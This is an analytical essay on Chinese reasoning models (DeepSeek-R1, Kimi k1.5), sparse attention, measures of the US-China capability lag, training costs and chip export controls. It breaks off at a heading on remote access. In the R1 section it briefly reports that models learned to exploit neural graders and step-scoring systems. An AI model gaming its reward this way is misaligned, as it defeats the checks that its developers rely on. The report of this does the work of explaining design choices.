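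DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Taking the most common answer does little for a model that does not reason at length. GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 answers per problem, because its attempts are separate guesses that do not correct one another.

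The team also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning, and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one example, the model stops in the middle of an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and reconsiders its steps. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged without anyone teaching it, which is true of the content. The timing was less spontaneous, because the engineers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

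Some of the score could reflect memorization, since the 2024 AIME took place before July 2024, when V3-Base's training data ends. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorization cannot explain most of the result.

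R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. To make the released R1, the team had annotators rewrite some of that reasoning in a natural, first-person style, used a language model to produce more like it, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples. They followed this with more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, below R1-Zero, and the later stages raised the score to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, level with o1's 75.7%, while R1 scored 71.5%. R1 improved on R1-Zero mostly in programming contests and following instructions.

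### What Moonshot did differently

Kimi k1.5 works with images as well as text. Moonshot fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so it has no counterpart to R1-Zero. Its update rule also compares attempts at the same problem, but it subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with two right attempts out of eight, the right ones would get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

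Moonshot put more effort than DeepSeek into keeping answers short. Among correct answers to the same problem, Moonshot rewarded the shortest and penalized the longest, and it also penalized long wrong answers. Because this slowed early learning, Moonshot phased it in gradually. It also ordered the problems from easy to hard, judging difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model solved them in ten tries.

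DeepSeek and Moonshot checked answers differently. DeepSeek used fixed rules for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because its team had seen models learn to exploit neural networks that graded their answers. Moonshot trained a neural network to grade mathematics, where the same answer can take many forms, and had it reason before grading. Both companies left out several more complicated techniques that many researchers expected to need: a network that predicts rewards, rewards for individual reasoning steps, and a search through possible continuations like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used for the board game Go.

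### What DeepSeek owed to o1

The best evidence that DeepSeek did not depend on OpenAI is its earlier work. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) introduced the GRPO method in February 2024, seven months before o1. Using this method and a large collection of mathematical web pages, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on a set of competition problems, close to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Several people who worked on the paper later helped build R1.

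The decisive discovery was that rewarding only final answers, on a large enough model and for long enough, produces long and useful reasoning. DeepSeek had published no such finding before September 2024. GRPO was not decisive, since a carefully tuned PPO, an algorithm from 2017, came close to the same accuracy when DeepSeek compared the two. The date of GRPO therefore shows that the company was already working on the problem and had good tools for it, but not that it had the solution.

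DeepSeek's failed attempts are also some evidence that it lacked inside knowledge of o1, since a company with that knowledge would have had less reason to spend time on them. The team tried rewarding separate steps of reasoning, but gave up because it is hard to define a step, harder to judge whether one is right, and easy for the model to exploit the system scoring the steps. It also tried an AlphaGo-style search, but found that text has too many possible continuations. Both approaches were natural guesses for anyone trying to work out o1 from the outside. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Hunter Lightman had published a method for rewarding single steps, and Lightman and Noam Brown, known for AI that plays poker, both worked on o1. The dates of DeepSeek's failures are not on record, though, and the team may have kept going after them because it knew OpenAI had succeeded.

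DeepSeek also tested whether its results depended on text produced by o1. It took a mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out, and trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of this size, 7 billion parameters, had failed. This one may have succeeded because Alibaba had already trained it heavily on mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without training on text from o1, but it does not show what the researchers had learned from OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek finished the tests after releasing R1, since the 2025 exam took place in February 2025.

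A week after R1's release, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's heads of research, wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew how o1 worked and could read DeepSeek's report, so he was about as well placed as anyone to judge how similar the methods were. He was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had found them independently, because he could not see what had happened inside the company. He also credited DeepSeek with only "some" of the ideas and implied that OpenAI had found them first. Around the same time, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. That allegation concerned DeepSeek's training data, while Chen was writing about ideas.

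The release of o1 is evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot did not develop their reasoning models entirely independently. It showed that such a model was possible, and OpenAI also disclosed in its announcement that the method was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, that it needed relatively little data, and that more compute kept improving the results. These details ruled out many other research directions and showed companies with few chips where to use them.

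The release dates suggest that OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview influenced the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek had GRPO in February 2024, and in May it released V2, the 230-billion-parameter model on which the training recipe later worked. Yet it showed no reasoning model until ten weeks after o1-preview. Moonshot and Alibaba released theirs in the same two weeks of November. If none of these laboratories had needed OpenAI's news, at least one would probably have released a reasoning model earlier. Recent improvements in base models' ability to guess answers could explain a cluster of releases in 2024, but not why it began just after OpenAI's announcement.

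Training was quick once the team knew what to do. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, a little over eight days, and R1 took about another 80 hours. Most of the time between o1-preview and R1 must have gone into finding the recipe, building the software and finishing V3, the model they were built on, which came out in late December.

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, Sam Altman wrote on X that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. He named no company and wrote this more than three weeks before R1's release, though people often quote it as a verdict on R1. After R1 appeared, he called it "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better ones, as Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025)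 reports.

Altman's point is sound, but it applies less to o1 than it would to an idea nobody else had thought of. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps, and that training a model on its own successful solutions improves it. OpenAI took the risk of trying the combination on a large scale and was the first to show that it works.

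On the scale of dependence, R1 therefore belongs between "aided by an existence proof" and "built on published methods". DeepSeek took its methods mostly from the open literature and its own earlier papers, and only in outline from OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not seek them out. It would probably have found the recipe without o1, because the tools were available, the goal was widely shared and DeepSeek was already working on mathematical reasoning. The release of o1 most likely saved it some months, perhaps as much as a year.

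R1 helped later groups much more than o1 had helped DeepSeek, because DeepSeek released R1's weights and a full description of the model. In Scientific American's September 2025 report *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 may have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the recipe was good enough to work without OpenAI's outputs.

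R1 and k1.5 are far more independent of each other than either is of o1. DeepSeek and Moonshot had both seen OpenAI's announcement, but neither could have used the other's report, since the two came out within hours of each other. Both companies still simplified the method in the same way, by leaving out the search, the step-by-step rewards and the prediction network. They differed in the update rule, the treatment of length and the checking of answers, as one would expect of two teams that shared a goal and a literature but not a design. Some ideas may also have spread by word of mouth, since researchers at Chinese laboratories know one another and change employers.

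### NSA and MoBA

Four weeks later, on 18 February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot again presented similar work on the same day. DeepSeek presented Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Moonshot presented Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), both of which aim to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Attention is the part of a language model that determines, for each token, how much every earlier token matters to it. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*²/2 such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. This especially affects reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

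Each company's solution divides the text into blocks, makes a summary of each block that takes little compute, and uses the summaries to choose a few blocks to attend to in full. In MoBA, the summary is an average over the block. With blocks of 4,096 tokens and 12 blocks chosen, each token in a text of about a million tokens attends to roughly 49,000 others, less than 5% of the total. NSA also attends to the summaries themselves, as a coarse view of the whole text, and to a window of the most recent tokens. The model learns how much weight to give the summaries, the chosen blocks and the recent window.

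DeepSeek designed NSA for models that use it from the start of pretraining, and tested it on a new model with 27 billion parameters. Moonshot designed MoBA so that engineers could add it to an existing model with some further training and switch back to full attention when they wanted. Moonshot was already using MoBA to answer long requests to Kimi.

No American model prompted the two sparse attention papers in the way that o1 prompted the reasoning models. Researchers had published on sparse attention since at least 2019, and both companies wanted to process longer texts at lower cost. These shared conditions are enough to explain the similarity. They have nothing to do with rivalry between countries, and they also apply to two companies in the same country that compete for the same users. If one paper had come from a Chinese laboratory and the other from an American one, many people would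 have seen them as copying, or as a move and countermove in a national contest.

The shared design of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's systems is stronger evidence of parallel development than the shared publication date. Moonshot may have published a finished paper earlier than planned after seeing DeepSeek's, but it could not have built, tested and deployed its system in the few hours between the two papers.

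## How far apart the two countries are, and how that is measured

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The two models did much the same thing about equally well, so those 130 days are a rough measure of how far behind DeepSeek was. General capability is harder to compare, because models differ in many skills and rarely have equal scores. In 2026, estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from about six weeks to about ten months. Much of that range comes from people using "the gap" to mean different things.

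### Score gaps and lags

A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test. A lag is a length of time. If T_US(*x*) is the date of the first American model at capability level *x*, and T_CN(*x*) the date of the first Chinese one, then

lag(*x*) = T_CN(*x*) − T_US(*x*)

Analysts cannot calculate the time lag between the two countries for a level that only one has reached. They therefore measure how far behind China is today by counting the days since an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model. This number grows by one every day until the next strong Chinese release, even if no American company releases a new model.

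Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he used one fixed version of the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he noted the day the weights came out and looked for the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model's score had changed.

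The gap also depends on the date from which it is counted. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish the weights on 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Counted from the announcement, the model was only 52 days behind.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. However, Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when it came out, is American and has open weights, and some strong Chinese models are closed.

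All of these are backward-looking lags. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach the United States' current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, and it equals the backward-looking lag only if both countries advance at the same steady speed.

Dividing a gap in scores by the leader's rate of improvement gives the lag in time. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found open models eight points behind closed ones on its index, or about four months. The closed models must therefore have been gaining about two points a month. If they had been gaining one, the same gap would have meant a lag of eight months.

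### The 2.7% on Arena

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". Its evidence is ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The Index gives the difference as 2.7%.

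Arena's ratings resemble chess ratings. If one model is *d* points above another, the expected share of votes it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 39-point gap, voters would prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time and the Chinese model's 44%. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the best American model, the expected split was 51 to 49.

The percentage means very little, because Arena's formula for expected votes uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected votes would stay the same, but the 39-point gap would be 1.6% instead of 2.7%. The comparison is also less dramatic than it looks, since OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's.

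Arena votes record which answer people prefer, and on an everyday question two good answers may be hard to tell apart even if one model can solve much harder problems than the other. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can test variants of a model without the results becoming public, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's standing on Arena.

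### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. A statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, so success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

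Epoch calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model's score so far and counting the time since the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The scores behind these figures stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year. The lag on 31 December was therefore eight and a half months. That figure depended on a very small difference between o3, which scored 146.8, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model, which scored 145.3 with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, the two would have been within a point of each other and the lag would have been less than seven months.

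### CAISI's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI for the US government. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it began that year with DeepSeek's. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American ones. In its most quoted result, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

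CAISI treats models like students who sit an exam. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI uses a program to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

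Arena's points convert to odds in the same way, but the two countries were only 39 points apart on Arena a few weeks earlier. Both results can be right, because Arena measures the odds of pleasing a voter and the other result measures the odds of solving a difficult task.

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes from the lower half of this table.

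| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
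| PortBench, unpublished | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. CAISI's mandate does give it an interest in the result, but it limited the room for bias by fixing its list of tests in advance, running the Chinese models on its own servers, and reproducing DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the models up properly. It could still have chosen tests that suit American models, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench.

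### Kimi K3

The strongest claim that China had caught up came in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web-page programming. On Arena's general text ranking, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, at $0.94 per task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

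Scaling01 examined which test results Moonshot chose to publish for K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 published tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 involved images or the use of software tools, none covered cybersecurity, and almost none covered serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

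On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, K3 scored 155.5 against Fable 5's 160, which placed K3 between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. The projected lag was longer. If their recent trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would each need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month and opened only to selected organisations.

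A week after the launch, a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested K3's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict "meh". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and noted that K3 lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

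K3 had dropped in the rankings by September, but K3.1 Pro brought Moonshot back up in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. In early December it was again 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models there, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3's gap had been three points, but Raschka's lag was almost the same in December (93 days) as when Moonshot released K3's weights (95 days). Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its Intelligence Index after 1 September, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports, so points from July and December are not directly comparable.

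### Cybersecurity

Governments pay most attention to the lag in hacking ability, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a model with open weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026 the institute gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

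CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was also four months older. The British institute warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The longer lag may mean that the April jumps are harder to copy, though Epoch and the British institute used different tests.

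### Why the estimates disagree

The table lists the lags of seven Chinese models in months, counted from each model's release. The two oldest figures on Artificial Analysis's indexes and the figures for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro come from Raschka and from yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*; the range for K3 combines figures from scaling01 and Raschka.

| Model | Release | Artificial Analysis indexes | Epoch's index | CAISI, all subjects | Hacking tests |
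|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | | 8 | 5 or more |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | | 6 | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–3.1 | 4.4–5.3 | | |
| GLM-5.3 | by September 2026 | | | | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 | | | |

V4 Pro is either two or eight months behind, depending on the measure. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of tests. Scaling01 found that tool use and short programming tasks made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Chinese models are strong at both. Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. On three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored above 95%.

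Some developers may also have trained on the test questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text from the web. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares 17 tests and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Training on test questions would produce that pattern but cannot fully explain it, since CTF-Archive is public and V4 Pro still scored 39 percentage points below GPT-5.5 there. The Chinese models' largest deficits are on long tasks that need many correct steps in a row, and private tests contain more of those.

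Unreleased models make the true lag longer than any of these figures. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and launched Fable 5, a public model of about the same ability, on 9 June. Counting from February instead of June will add three and a half months to the lag of a Chinese model that matches Mythos Preview. Chinese laboratories may also hold back models, but scaling01 thinks American ones test theirs for about a month longer before release.

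Release dates also depend on what competitors are doing. GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven days before K3. If Moonshot had released K3 first, it would have ranked second on the Intelligence Index at release instead of third, with the same capabilities. Companies can shorten the measured lag by rushing out a model to answer a rival, or lengthen it by waiting for a better moment.

Most rankings compare each model at its best, regardless of cost, and the order can change at a fixed budget. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of CAISI's seven comparisons. The British institute paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 and estimated $1.19 for V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. A low price per token does not always make a task cheap. Semafor reports that K3 used far more tokens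 than its American rivals.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 and about four months to match o1-preview. Most of that improvement came around the turn of 2025, when DeepSeek released V3, which was nearly ten months behind, and then, four weeks later, R1, which was just over four months behind.

Since then the lag has gone up and down without a clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On the private tests in the LessWrong comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025. The lag clearly shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 only on the hacking tests, and the October result for GLM-5.3 puts that in doubt. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar pattern since 2023, in which open models close in on a leading closed model and a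 new closed model then pulls away.

The Decoder points out that the gap is widening on CAISI's chart but holding steady on the Intelligence Index. Both measure the gap in points. If the leader speeds up, a follower that stays exactly eight months behind will fall further behind in points.

The data support an overall American lead of months rather than years throughout the period, but not the claim that Kimi K3 erased it. They are too sparse for forecasts. Scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on one and never on the other. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. It found that open models lag by 4.4 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. The dates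 also cannot show how much of the lag comes from China's shortage of chips, or how much distillation shortens it.

A lag that stays the same in months can still matter more as progress speeds up, or as Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now". On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored about 460 points above GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader has about a quarter of the leader's odds of solving a given task.

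## What chips, money and people explain

American companies have many times the money and chips of their Chinese competitors, yet Chinese companies release similar models only months later. This is partly because a model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to develop it, so each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same gain. A developer with a tenth of the compute is one such gain behind, and it can reach the same performance later as chips improve, budgets grow and engineers learn to train more efficiently.

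Epoch AI has estimated that the compute in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Taking four for the first figure, the two together multiply "effective compute" by *G* = 12 a year. If a follower uses the same methods as the leader and always has 1/*k* of its compute, then

lag in months = 12 × ln *k* / ln *G*

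| Leader's compute advantage, *k* | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 6.7 months |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 23 | 15 months |

The last row uses the ratio of US to Chinese private AI investment in 2025. Most 2026 estimates put the lag at four to eight months, which corresponds to an advantage of only about two to five times. The investment ratio is larger than that, probably both because investment is a poor guide to the compute that goes into each country's best models and because Chinese developers get help that the formula leaves out, such as distillation.

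### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, is the usual example of a cheap Chinese model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the rest of the training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

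That figure covers only the final run. It excludes salaries, failed runs, earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove one component to see what it contributed. The final run used the 2,048 chips for 57 days, and using them for experiments during the rest of the year would cost another $30 million at the same price. DeepSeek also had access to many more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company and its parent hedge fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, a figure that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

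American final training runs also cost much less than the annual budgets of American laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei favours export controls and had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but other figures support his claim. The chip-hours in the table come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), except those for Meta's Llama, which come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

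| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 30.8 million | H100 |
| Apertus-70B | Public institutions, Switzerland | about 6 million | H200 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 2.8 million | H800 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | 2.1 million | H100 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | MiniMax, China | 0.26 million | H800 |

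OpenAI's gpt-oss came out eight months after V3 and took fewer chip-hours, so small final training runs are not unique to Chinese labs. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and the number of operations in pretraining, estimated by the usual rule of thumb, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Meta trained all 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek used 37 billion of V3's parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 11 to 12 times fewer. DeepSeek saved money through the design of the model, rather than by getting noticeably more work out of each chip than Meta did.

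### Experiments and users

A laboratory uses its chips for final training runs, experiments and answering users' questions, and final runs often take the smallest share. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. The final runs of the models OpenAI released took only a minority of the $5 billion. The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only one run, so it is not comparable to an American company's yearly spending, which covers all of its work.

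This distinction helps explain why American and Chinese models are similar. Much experimental compute goes into ideas that fail, and once one lab has shown that something can be done, others can skip many of those ideas. The American advantage in compute for experiments therefore affects who gets a new method first more than who has it a year later.

A shortage of chips for serving users limits a company's income more directly. In February 2025, after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company temporarily stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts because it lacked server capacity. Publishing a model's weights eases the shortage because other companies can run the model on their own chips, but those companies then collect the fees.

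### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

US export controls require a licence to supply advanced chips, chip-making tools or computing services to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On 7 October 2022 it restricted chips above certain performance thresholds, supercomputers that contain them and the equipment for making the chips, according to Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*. The month before, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, whereas earlier policy had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

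The controls also apply to chips made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* points out that every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covered every advanced graphics processor in the world. BIS would normally refuse licences for sales to China.

The 2022 thresholds covered a chip's computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling the H800 in China, a chip that does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed threshold with one for performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). That ended sales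 of the H800, but V3 shows that DeepSeek already had thousands.

BIS then moved against China's own chip production with a December 2024 rule that added export controls on more manufacturing equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Sales to China and to Chinese-owned companies still needed a licence, but according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS treated renting out chips to train Chinese models only as a warning sign of possible military use.

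### The H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China also could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

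The limit of half of US sales is generous. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank that criticised the policy, cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would allow about a million for China. Far fewer arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved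 AI chips to China* (2026).

The chips in Hong Kong would fill nearly 300 clusters of the size DeepSeek used for V3. China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore partly its own government's choice, since it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The economist Haishi Li says in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that American controls slow China's AI companies but give its chipmakers the whole domestic market. Those chipmakers currently cannot meet demand. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that this could begin to change in 2027 and that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia.

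### The rule on remote access

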